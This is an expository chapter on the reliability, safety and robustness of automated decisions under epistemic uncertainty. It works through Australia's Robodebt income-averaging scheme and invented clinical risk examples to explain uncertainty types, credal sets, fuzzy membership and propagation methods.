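# Reliability and safety of AI systems that make ethically sensitive decisions under epistemic uncertainty

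## Ethically sensitive decisions, and what reliability, safety and robustness mean

Computer systems now decide, or help people decide, which patient a doctor sees first, who gets a loan and who owes money to the state. A mistake in such a decision can harm or wrong the person it concerns. These systems also work under epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more or better information could reduce. For example, a measurement may be inaccurate, or a rule may rest on an assumption that fits some people but not others. Researchers who study the reliability and safety of such systems ask how often they decide as they should, what harm they do, and what evidence would justify relying on them.

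Australia's Robodebt scheme is among the best documented failures of this kind. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and tried to recover welfare payments that the government believed it had overpaid. Its software automatically applied fixed arithmetic that officials had settled beforehand, without any machine learning. Robodebt is a good first case because the calculation is simple enough to follow by hand.

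### How an annual income became a debt

Australian law ties many welfare benefits to what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone with irregular work may be entitled to a full payment one fortnight and nothing the next, so recipients had to report their earnings for each fortnight. The tax office instead held the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement for the people affected, Justice Murphy (2021) described how the scheme worked. The software averaged the income recorded by the tax office over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the comparison indicated an overpayment, the software sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the information. If the person did not answer adequately by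 the deadline, the software assumed that they had earned the average every fortnight and issued a debt notice.

Take an invented case, with simplified benefit rules. A woman earns 26,000 dollars between July and December, 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and then loses her job. From January to June she draws a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight, earns nothing, and truthfully reports nothing. Suppose a recipient may earn 150 dollars a fortnight before the benefit shrinks, and every dollar above that takes 50 cents off it. Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her 26,000 dollars in that financial year. The software averages the income over 26 fortnights, works out the apparent overpayment in each benefit fortnight, and adds up the 13 of them:

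$$\frac{26{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000 \qquad 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 150) = 425 \qquad 13 \times 425 = 5{,}525$$

She owes nothing but gets a bill for 5,525 dollars. Under these rules, anyone who earned more than 3,900 dollars (150 times 26) in the working half of the year and nothing in the benefit half would have received a bill for a debt they didn't owe.

Many recipients were like her. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the inquiry into it, gave the example of students, whose academic year straddles two tax years. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to the officials in charge that many recipients have casual or intermittent work.

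By his account, the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, an average of about 4,070 dollars each. It collected about 751 million dollars from roughly 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. It later withdrew the debts and promised refunds.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the inquiry concluded that averaging was not how the Social Security Act required officials to calculate income, that it often produced inaccurate results, and that the demands caused suffering to recipients and their dependants. A government release by Dreyfus, Albanese and colleagues, *Final Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the inquiry's description of the scheme as "a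 crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt compensation is still being paid. *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page by Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, lists about 112 million dollars in settlement payments in 2022 and a second settlement for a further 475 million dollars, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. Gordon Legal, the law firm the court appointed to administer the second settlement, expected to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027.

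### From input to outcome

The invented case has six stages, and most automated decisions have the same six.

| Stage | What it is | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the system is told or measures about the case at hand | 26,000 dollars from the employer; zero earnings reported for January to June; no reply to the letter |
| Parameter or assumption | A number, or a premise, fixed in the system before the case arrives | Equal pay in all 26 fortnights; 150 dollars of free earnings; 50 cents per dollar |
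| Score | What the system computes from the inputs and parameters | An apparent overpayment of 425 dollars a fortnight |
| Decision threshold | The score at which the system's action changes | Anything above zero |
| Action | What the system does | A debt notice for 5,525 dollars |
| Outcome | What happens to a person | She pays money she does not owe, or spends weeks hunting for old payslips |

The stages are the same in a machine-learning system, where the parameters may be millions of coefficients that the software has fitted to past data, and in a system that weighs moral considerations, where some of the parameters may be moral weights.

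The error in this case was the assumption of equal pay, which affected every later step. The employer's total, the woman's reports and the division by 26 were all correct. The software also did damage by treating the missing reply as confirmation of the averaged figure.

Until Robodebt, a person reviewed a discrepancy before it became a debt. According to the Royal Commission's overview chapter, which the Tasmanian Times (2023) reprinted in *Report*, compliance officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records. From September 2016, Robodebt sent 20,000 notifications a week.

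Some people had noticed the assumption. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not fit the legislation, and policy advice given at the same time said that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the inquiry had referred to it.

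Despite this doubt, the department launched the online system without properly evaluating its pilot. Comparing the pilot's results with real payslips could have shown how often it was wrong to assume equal pay in every period. Murphy counted about 29 tribunal decisions up to the end of May 2017 that had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

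The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that departments document the basis for the assumptions and inputs in similar budget measures, and that agencies let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. Progress on a general law has been slow. The Vietnamese news service Tin Tức TTXVN (2026) reported in *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* that, as of November 2026, the government had not said when it would publish a draft framework for automated decisions, though a member's bill on the subject had been before the House since September.

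### Reliability, safety and robustness

Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do, under stated conditions and over a stated period. How reliable a system is therefore depends heavily on what it is meant to do. Judged against the system's own written rules, the averaging step was about as reliable as a calculation can be, because the same total over the same period always gives the same share. The surrounding software was less reliable. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names. But if the averaging step was meant to find people who really owed money, it failed for the invented woman on every run.

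The two standards are easy to confuse, and the Ombudsman applied the first in his 2017 investigation. His report criticised the planning and testing but found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). He had examined the business rules and concluded that the debts were accurate on the information available. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The qualification "on the information available" should have worried them, because that information was an annual total and the law required fortnightly figures.

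Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, including harm done while the system works as specified. Robodebt, for example, harmed people in normal operation. In their objections to the settlement, members of the class action told the court of financial hardship, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and, in some cases, suicide. An unreliable system can still be safe, as the Robodebt software would have been for welfare recipients if it had crashed before sending any letters.

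Calling a risk unacceptable is a moral judgement, and the chance to correct the figure did not make this scheme's risk acceptable. Its defenders could argue that every recipient got that chance, so averaging was used only for people who had passed it up. A good correction step can, in principle, make a rough first estimate tolerable, but this one failed in practice. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Letters went to addresses that could be years out of date, and they asked about earnings up to five years back, when the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017 the department's figures showed debts based on averaging for 76 per cent of those in the online scheme, 99,404 people. A safeguard that most people never reach cannot be the main reason for considering a system safe, and the pilots had already given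 the department reason to expect that most people would not reach this one.

Robustness is the degree to which a decision stays the same across a stated set of changes that should not alter it. Suppose the employer had written "July to December" on the woman's tax record instead of the whole financial year. Her work, pay and entitlement would be the same, but the software would spread the 26,000 dollars over 13 fortnights, at 2,000 dollars each, and attribute nothing to the benefit months. It would then find no debt instead of a debt of 5,525 dollars, so the decision is not robust to this clerical difference.

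Suppose instead that the record is the same, but she earned the 26,000 dollars between January and June, while drawing the benefit and reporting nothing. She was entitled to no benefit in those months and owes 7,800 dollars, but the software still calculates a debt of 5,525 dollars. This is a defect because the answer should have changed, yet a test that measured only stability would count it in the system's favour. Anyone who claims that a system is robust therefore needs to list the changes the claim covers and explain why each should make no difference.

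*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) puts safety and robustness under a single heading. That is reasonable in a checklist for developers, because fragile systems are often dangerous, but the two need separate evidence. For example, a system that demanded 5,525 dollars from everybody would be perfectly robust, because its output would never change, but that would not make it safe.

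### What makes a decision ethically sensitive

Corrêa and Mönig also ask for human oversight "particularly in critical or ethically sensitive situations", but this phrase is hard to apply. A workable definition is that a decision is ethically sensitive if a mistake could harm or wrong someone, or if the decision trades off one person's claims against another's.

Wronging someone means denying them something they are owed. This can happen without harming them, that is, without leaving them worse off. About 52,000 people in the Robodebt class action had received a demand but never paid. Murphy held that they had suffered no economic loss and could not succeed in a claim for restitution. Most people would still say the state wronged them by telling them, with no legal basis, that they owed it money.

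The last part of the definition covers decisions that contain no error. A hospital triage tool ranks patients for treatment. If it ranks a dying patient below one with a sprained ankle, the error may kill. But even when the tool ranks correctly by its own standard, one patient may have the more urgent need and another the better chance of recovery. One of them still has to wait, and somebody has decided whose claim counts for more. Triage is ethically sensitive on both grounds, and so is Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets how much home care an older person receives. Tin Tức TTXVN reported that the tool regularly underestimates people's needs and that human assessors are not allowed to correct its wrong results.

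Many of a film recommender's decisions are trivial, because a bad suggestion only wastes an evening and nobody is entitled to a good one. But the same software may show a film about suicide to a teenager in despair, or decide which small studios find an audience. The definition applies to decisions, so one system can make many trivial ones and a few ethically sensitive ones. Corrêa and Mönig describe the EU AI Act as grading obligations by the risk a system poses to fundamental rights (minimal, limited, high or unacceptable). The Act works mostly at the level of systems and their uses, so it can miss sensitive decisions made by a system whose other decisions are trivial.

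The loan model is harder to classify. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10 per cent, and an applicant who would have repaid is scored at 11 per cent. The refusal may not have harmed her, since she is no worse off than before she applied and a private lender may owe nobody a loan. But if the score came from someone else's record, she can fairly complain that the lender never considered *her*, even if she had no right to the loan. Wrongly approving a loan can also do damage, because an applicant who cannot repay it may be ruined. On balance, loan decisions belong inside the definition, though a reader who thinks lenders don't owe applicants even a fair hearing will exclude some refusals.

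Almost any decision could harm somebody, so the broader objection that the definition lets in everything is partly right. But sensitivity comes in degrees, and it rises with how bad, how likely and how hard to undo the harm would be. No sharp line separates the film from the loan, so an organisation that needs one for practical purposes has to draw and defend its own. It should at least not do so by looking at one step in isolation. Robodebt's first letter only asked for information, but a debt followed whenever the recipient didn't reply, so sending the letter was already an ethically sensitive decision.

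## Epistemic uncertainty, chance, vagueness and moral disagreement

Uncertainty about what a Robodebt recipient earned each fortnight was epistemic, because payslips would have settled it. Other doubts remain even after all the documents have been collected. The outcome may depend on chance, a word in the rule may be vague, or people may disagree about what matters most. A designer who confuses these kinds of doubt may order tests that cannot help, or accept a guess when one test would have settled the question.

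### One refusal, four kinds of doubt

In another invented case, a man of 71 has a spreading skin infection in his leg and refuses to go to hospital. A system advises the doctor on the telephone whether to accept his refusal.

Nobody has measured his lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during a dangerous infection. Suppose that among untreated patients like him, 30 in 100 of those with high lactate become critically ill, against 4 in 100 of those with normal lactate, and that half of them have high lactate. Without the test, his risk is

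$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.17$$

A blood test would replace 17 per cent with either 30 or 4. This part of the uncertainty is epistemic.

If the result is high, nobody can tell whether he will be one of the 30 or one of the 70, and in this simple model knowing more about him would not help. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric (from *alea*, Latin for dice), which means it comes from variation that persists even when the process is fully known.

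The service accepts a refusal if the patient is competent, meaning able to make the decision in question. This man can repeat the risk back to the doctor, but he can't follow her when she compares his options, and his reasons change. She might learn everything about his thinking and still find him neither clearly competent nor clearly incompetent. "Competent", like "severe", is vague because it has borderline cases that further facts do not settle. Some philosophers hold that vague words do have exact boundaries, which nobody can discover, and that would make vagueness a form of ignorance. The dispute matters little to a designer, because on either view examining the man again would not reveal a boundary.

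Finally, suppose everyone agrees that he is competent and that his risk is 30 per cent. One doctor would leave him alone, while another would visit him and try to change his mind. They disagree about how much his autonomy, his right to run his own life, should count against his health. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which values or principles should govern a decision, or how much each should count. Disagreement is a reason to feel this uncertainty, but each can occur without the other, since two doctors who disagree may both be quite certain, and a single doctor may be torn. If moral questions have true answers, moral uncertainty is also a lack of knowledge, but a blood test can't reduce it.

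The four can affect one another. For example, some ethicists think a riskier refusal requires greater competence. If they are right, the lactate result would also change how competent the man needs to be.

### Where ignorance enters a system

Measured inputs are the obvious source of epistemic uncertainty. The man's thermometer, for example, may be off by half a degree. A missing input, such as his lactate level, does more damage when software substitutes an average and then treats it as a measurement.

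Problems with labels are harder to spot. A label is the recorded outcome that a machine-learning model learns from, and it often stands in for what the designer wants to predict. If the service wants to predict critical illness but uses admission to intensive care as its label, a man who refuses hospital and dies at home is recorded as a good outcome.

Epistemic uncertainty can also concern the model's parameters and form. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely cited survey, distinguishes uncertainty about which type of model is right from uncertainty about how close the fitted model comes to the best one of its type. A model in which risk always rises with temperature will underestimate the risk to a patient whose dangerous infection has made him cold, however many records it is trained on. Flexible models such as neural networks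 largely avoid this problem, but they need more data to fit well.

Strong assumptions can also make a model look more certain than it should. In one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, a learner separates two classes of points by drawing a rectangle around one class. If it may draw only upright rectangles, every rectangle that fits the data puts a particular new point in the same class. If it may also draw tilted rectangles, some that fit the same data put the point in the other class. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats doubt about whether the variables and categories are adequate as a separate kind, ontological uncertainty. For example, the telephone system might have no variable for whether anybody at home would notice the man getting worse.

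### Moral weights taken from people

Designers sometimes ask people which of two cases should come first and work out moral weights from the answers. They often fit a linear model, which gives each feature $x_i$ a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, examined whether people reason this way. Between January and July 2024 they interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant imagined helping a hospital committee write its rules, discussed which facts about a patient should matter, and then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons. The profiles listed the years of life the patient would gain, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years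 on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

The researchers built the first comparison separately for each participant, setting two features that the person had called relevant against each other. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone. Boerstler and colleagues had found earlier that many people changed their answers to these two when they saw them again. Of the 20 participants, 14 chose patient A in one of them and 12 did so in the other.

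Many participants said that weighing features came closest to how they had decided, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. Ten applied cut-offs or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a fixed weight cannot express. One considered only whether there were any dependants, not how many, reasoning that one child losing a parent was already enormous suffering. A linear model cannot represent this with a single weight per dependant, because the weight would have to be positive for the first and zero for the second. Others thought dependants mattered only if they were young.

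Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. One had said that working hours should not matter, then started using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A designer could average a person's answers if they varied at random, but if the person had abandoned an earlier answer after thinking of a new reason, the average would still include it.

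Twenty interviews are enough to show that people reason in these ways, but not how common each way is. Two of the three comparisons were already known to produce unstable answers, so people probably waver less over easier cases than the study suggests. Its argument against fixed weights doesn't depend on how common each way of reasoning is, because a linear model of even one person fails if that person considers only whether someone has dependants, and not how many.

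More interviews would reduce the epistemic uncertainty about what people think, but might not reduce the moral uncertainty about who should get the kidney. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful for this decision, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

### Four representations and what each asserts

A system has to store its uncertainty in some form, and the form determines what it can express.

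| Representation | For the man with the infected leg | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| One probability distribution | 17 per cent critical illness, 83 per cent none | Exactly these odds |
| Interval | A risk between 4 and 30 per cent | The value lies in this range; nothing about where |
| Credal set | All the distributions that fit the evidence | Any of these may be right; no ranking among them |
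| Fuzzy membership degree | The infection is severe to degree 0.6 | How well a word fits the facts; nothing about chance |

Bird, Williamson and Leonelli (2023) point out in *On the Meaning of Uncertainty for Ethical AI* that a single probability can describe either how often something happens among similar people or how strongly the modeller believes it. The same neural network can produce either kind, depending on how the modeller fits it. A doctor who acts on the second kind is adopting the modeller's belief and should know that.

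A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias could be anything. Averaging over the possible biases gives heads a probability of one half in both cases. A second-order distribution, which assigns probabilities to the probabilities, distinguishes the two coins. For the man, it would put half its weight on a risk of 30 per cent and half on a risk of 4 per cent, though someone must still supply those weights.

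An interval can express ignorance without assigning probabilities to the values inside it. Suppose all anyone knows about a cube is that its side is between 1 and 3 centimetres, which means its volume is between 1 and 27 cubic centimetres. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the side is under 2 centimetres is one half. But if every volume is equally likely, the chance that the volume is under 8 cubic centimetres, which is the same event, is 7 in 26, or about 27 per cent. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this kind of example to argue that an even spread of probability is a poor way to express ignorance. The intervals for side and volume are consistent with each other because neither adds anything to what is known.

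A credal set is a set of probability distributions, all compatible with the evidence. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define the lower and upper probability of an event $A$ as the smallest and largest values that any distribution $P$ in the set $\mathcal{C}$ gives it:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} P(A) \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} P(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$$

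A credal set can record how probabilities vary together, which separate intervals cannot. Suppose one model gives the man a 70 per cent chance of recovering at home, a 26 per cent chance of needing hospital later and a 4 per cent chance of critical illness. A second model gives 50, 20 and 30 per cent. Let the credal set contain these two distributions and every mixture of them. Separate intervals would also allow 50, 26 and 24 per cent, but no mixture produces that distribution, because in this set a 50 per cent chance of recovery always comes with a 30 per cent chance of critical illness. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that choosing an action from a credal set needs a further rule. The next section covers calculation with intervals and distributions, and a later section compares rules for choosing an action.

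A fuzzy membership degree has a different job. It states how far a case fits a vague word, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Let the membership of "severe" rise evenly from 0, when the redness on the leg is 5 centimetres across, to 1 at 15 centimetres. The man's redness measures 11 centimetres:

$$\frac{11 - 5}{15 - 5} = 0.6$$

The man's infection is severe to degree 0.6, which differs from a 60 per cent chance of being severe because its size is already known. Suppose a woman telephones but cannot see the back of her own leg. From past calls, the service puts a 60 per cent chance on redness of 20 centimetres, which is fully severe, and 40 per cent on 3 centimetres, which is not severe at all. Among 100 women like her, about 60 would have a plainly severe infection and about 40 a plainly mild one, whereas 100 men like him would all have borderline infections. A middling treatment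 might suit all of the men and none of the women, but a system that stored only the number 0.6 could not distinguish the two groups.

Probabilities and degrees of membership also combine differently. The probability that an infection is both severe and not severe is zero, but under a common fuzzy rule, which takes the smaller degree, the man's infection is both to degree 0.4. A vague word can also apply to an uncertain measurement. If the tape measurement may be off by a centimetre, his degree of membership lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

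### Is the line between ignorance and chance real?

Most researchers who distinguish chance from ignorance accept that the distinction depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until somebody knows the coin's physical state well enough to predict how it will land. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about adding a feature to a model. If the telephone system has no field for lactate, the man's 17 per cent looks like pure chance, but part of it becomes ignorance once the field is added.

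The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is still useful, but it is risky to excuse errors as aleatoric. An organisation that calls its remaining errors irreducible has shown only that they are irreducible with the inputs it chose. It should also say what else it could have measured, and at what cost.

Machine-learning researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. They usually measure it by taking the entropy of the overall prediction, which is its spread in bits, and subtracting the average entropy that would remain if the unknown quantity were known. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition and measure contradict each other.

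Young's example is abstract, but it fits the man's case. Suppose all the service's records come from patients who accepted treatment, and a hidden coin toss has determined whether untreated patients get worse but has no effect on treated ones. A million more records of treated patients would provide no information about the coin. The measure therefore always classes the full bit of uncertainty as epistemic, but under the definition it cannot be epistemic, because training data never reduce it. Yet following up a single untreated patient would remove the uncertainty.

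Young's solution is to ask whether the uncertainty could be reduced by more data from the same source or by data from a different one. The definition used here, "more or better information", covers both. Even data of the right kind may not be enough if there is little of it. In a version of the example with some noise, if one record in a thousand came from an untreated patient, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty would remain after 500 records. A hospital can't withhold treatment to get the missing data, though it can find out what happened to people who refused treatment.

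In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They propose replacing the distinction with definitions based on the decision to be made and the loss that each mistake would cause. Uncertainty is then the loss a decision-maker expects even after choosing the best action, and its reducible part is the amount by which new data is expected to lower that loss.

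The man's case shows how much this can change. By the entropy measure his uncertainty is 0.66 bits, of which the lactate test would remove about 0.10 on average, or 15 per cent. Now suppose that a nurse's visit would certainly prevent critical illness, and that the service counts such an illness as ten times as costly as a visit. Without the test it should send the nurse, at a cost of 1, since staying away has an expected cost of 1.7. With the test it would send her only if his lactate were high, and the expected cost falls to

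$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (10 \times 0.04) = 0.7$$

The test now removes 30 per cent of the uncertainty, twice the share it removed when uncertainty was measured by entropy. The loss-based account is more useful for a system that has to make decisions. Its weakness is that it depends on the figure of ten, which is a moral weight, and the kidney interviews give little reason to think that people can supply such figures precisely. It also relies on a single set of beliefs, and as Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the best action under those beliefs may be a bad one if they do not match reality.

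### Can a model report its own ignorance?

An ordinary classifier's confidence is a poor measure of its epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image classifier got wrong with 83 and 88 per cent confidence. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the use of a single probability distribution, which must divide exactly 100 per cent among the possible answers and so cannot leave any probability unassigned. They propose that models output credal sets or random sets instead.

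A random set gives weight to groups of answers as well as to single ones. For the man, a model might put 0.1 on critical illness, 0.6 on no critical illness and 0.3 on "either". The probability of critical illness is then between 0.1 and 0.4, and the gap of 0.3 represents the model's ignorance. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) presents a neural network that works this way.

Bayesians, who represent belief by probabilities and update them on evidence, often reply that someone who must act now needs only the overall probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman answer that many decisions can wait, and that it then matters whether a test would help. This is a good reason to separate ignorance from chance, but it does not by itself show that a model needs sets of probabilities, because a second-order distribution (a probability distribution over probabilities) can also separate them.

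The experimental evidence for using sets comes mostly from image recognition. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Manchingal and colleagues report that models using credal or random sets were better than Bayesian models and ensembles at telling familiar kinds of picture from unfamiliar ones. The set-based models were also more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. However, the researchers promote these methods themselves, and the unfamiliar pictures in their test came from a different collection. The test doesn't show whether such models would recognize an ethically unusual case that resembles familiar ones in the data, as the case of a patient who refuses treatment may.

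Other work gives reason to doubt that any of these outputs measures ignorance itself. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which supposed measures of ignorance and supposed measures of chance did about equally well at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement among human labellers. According to *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), existing methods leave out bias, which is the error caused by a model's built-in assumptions, and each method captures only part of the variation between possible models.

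Young's results on ensembles are more damaging. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, and developers often take disagreement among its members as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that under one kind of training, the disagreement shrinks to nothing while the real uncertainty stays the same. Under another kind, the disagreement reflects only the networks' random starting values, multiplied by a setting that the developer chose. Chau and colleagues list a set of trained predictors among the usual ways to build a credal set. If training makes those predictors agree while the real uncertainty remains, the credal set will be too narrow, although Young's results don't directly refute credal sets.

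Bad labels can also make a model's confidence misleading. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) observes that existing deep-learning methods for credal prediction assume precise training labels. If the records count a death at home as a good outcome, a model can predict the recorded outcomes with justified confidence and still be badly wrong about how patients fare.

So a learned model can usefully flag inputs unlike its training data, and developers can test how well it does this. It is much less able to flag a gap that affects all its data. Five networks trained on the same treated patients might all put the man's risk at 5 per cent. Somebody has to ask how the service collected its records to find out why their agreement doesn't support that estimate.

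## How uncertainty in inputs and parameters reaches the decision

Once a system's developers have written down what they don't know, they can work out how that uncertainty affects the decision. Engineers call this step propagation. Several methods exist, and they can give quite different results for the same case because each adds its own assumptions. One invented risk model is enough to compare them.

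### One patient, three calculations

Suppose a hospital monitors patients at home after they leave. A device works out a severity score $x$ from each patient's pulse and breathing, and software turns the score into a probability $p$ of serious harm within a day. It calculates the log-odds of harm, which is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3 + bx \qquad b = 0.5$$

The hospital sends a nurse if the risk $p$ is above 0.25. For a woman whose device reads 4, the log-odds are −1 and the risk is $1/(1+e) = 0.27$, so the nurse goes. The risk is 0.25 at a score of about 3.80. If her true score is more than about 0.2 below the reading, the hospital would not send the nurse if it knew that score.

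The quickest method is the first-order formula, which treats the risk curve as a straight line near the reading. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)b$, so an error of 1 in the score changes the risk by about

$$0.27 \times 0.73 \times 0.5 \times 1 \approx 0.10$$

The formula gives her a risk of 0.17 if the true score is 3 and 0.37 if it is 5, close to the exact figures of 0.18 and 0.38. It fails for large errors in the score. If the true score were 0, the straight line would give an impossible risk of −0.12, while the exact risk is 0.05.

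Simulation avoids approximating the curve with a straight line. A computer draws, say, 100,000 possible true scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculates the risk for each. About 42 per cent of the risks fall below the threshold, and the middle 95 per cent lie between 0.12 and 0.50. The average is 0.28, slightly above the original 0.27 because the curve bends upwards. This average is still above the threshold, so the 42 per cent is not in itself a reason to keep the nurse at home.

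The simulation also assumes that all true scores are equally common among patients. A manufacturer who tests the device learns how its readings scatter around a known true score, but the simulation needs to use how true scores scatter around a known reading. The two are the same only under that assumption. If patients' true scores are instead normally distributed around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, most readings of 4 come from patients with lower scores, and the chance that the woman's true risk is below the threshold rises from 42 to 87 per cent. The programmer should also check how the developers fitted $b$. If they used readings from the same device in similar patients, the curve already allows for the device's errors, and the simulation would count them twice.

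Interval calculation needs no distribution. Suppose the true score lies between 3 and 5, and $b$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Risk rises with both, so the extremes come from the two lowest values and the two highest:

$$-3 + 0.4 \times 3 = -1.8 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.14 \qquad -3 + 0.6 \times 5 = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.50$$

The threshold is inside this range, so the evidence allows either decision. This result is reliable only if the bounds are correct. If the simulation's normal distribution were right, the true score would be outside 3 to 5 about a third of the time.

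### Keeping chance and ignorance apart

A hospital planning its nursing rota has a different problem. Its patients really do differ, and it may know how but not know $b$. Suppose their true scores are normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, the device is perfect, and $b$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. What share of patients will be below the threshold?

In a nested simulation, the programmer picks one value of $b$, simulates the whole population of patients with it, and records the share below the threshold. Then she repeats this with another value of $b$. The inner loop over patients represents chance, and the outer loop over values of $b$ represents ignorance. If $b$ is 0.4, 77 per cent of patients are below the threshold, and if it is 0.6, 20 per cent are.

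If she instead drew a new $b$ for every patient, with all values from 0.4 to 0.6 equally likely, she would get a single answer of about 45 per cent. The hospital would then plan for just over half its patients to need a nurse. But $b$ is the same for every patient, so the true share may be 23 or 80 per cent.

A probability box records the nested result. For every level of risk, it gives the lowest and highest share of patients who could be at or below that level. At a risk of 0.25 the share is between 20 and 77 per cent, and at 0.50 it is between 84 and nearly 100 per cent. When plotted, these limits form two rising curves whose slope represents variation among patients. The gap between the curves represents uncertainty about $b$, so a better study of $b$ would narrow the gap without changing the variation among patients.

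The box loses some information because it allows any distribution that fits between the curves, including ones that no value of $b$ would produce. A programmer can also draw it too narrow by trying too few values in the outer loop. Here the two end values of $b$ are enough because risk always rises with $b$, but in a model with many parameters the extremes may be hard to find.

| Method | Result | What it assumes |
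|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | Risk of 0.27, give or take 0.10 | The curve is nearly straight over the range of the error |
| Simulation | 42 per cent chance that the true risk is below 0.25 | A complete distribution for everything uncertain, including how the errors are related |
| Intervals | Risk between 0.14 and 0.50 | The bounds really do contain the true values |
| Probability box | Between 20 and 77 per cent of patients below 0.25 | A known distribution for what varies, and sound bounds for what is unknown |

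### Errors that move together

When several quantities are uncertain, the result depends on whether their errors are related. Programmers often assume the errors are independent because this makes the calculation easy, but the assumption can make the answer look much more precise than the evidence justifies.

Suppose the device takes 25 readings from the woman, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1, and they average 4. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out and the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that her true risk is below the threshold then falls from 42 to 16 per cent. But if all the errors come from a badly fitted sensor, the 25 readings are no better than one, and the chance is still 42 per cent. Someone who expected the readings to agree might not notice the difference, and only a second sensor or a known reference value could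 show that they were all wrong.

Analysts can sometimes calculate bounds on a risk without assuming anything about dependence. Suppose the hospital has two alarms, and each misses 5 per cent of emergencies. If the misses are independent, both alarms miss 0.25 per cent of emergencies. If the alarms always miss the same emergencies, both miss 5 per cent. Without evidence about dependence, the hospital can claim only that the figure is between 0 and 5 per cent. A claim that the second alarm makes the system twenty times safer would rest entirely on the assumption of independence.

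Ignoring dependence can also make a result too wide. Suppose the sensor has a constant offset of up to 1 in either direction and reads 4 in both the morning and the evening. Both true scores are between 3 and 5, so a simple interval calculation puts the change between −2 and 2. But the constant offset cancels in the subtraction, so the true change is 0.

### Small errors, different actions

A score of 3.79 gives a risk of 0.249 and a score of 3.81 gives 0.251. No doctor would treat these patients differently on medical grounds, yet only one of them gets a nurse. A threshold turns a tiny difference in the score into the whole difference between acting and not acting. Further away from it, even large errors may not matter. For a patient with a reading of 8, the risk is 0.73 and the score would have to be wrong by more than 4 for the decision to flip. The accuracy of a system across all patients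 therefore reveals little about a particular decision. What matters is how far the case is from the threshold compared with how wrong the score could be. (Where the threshold itself should come from is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

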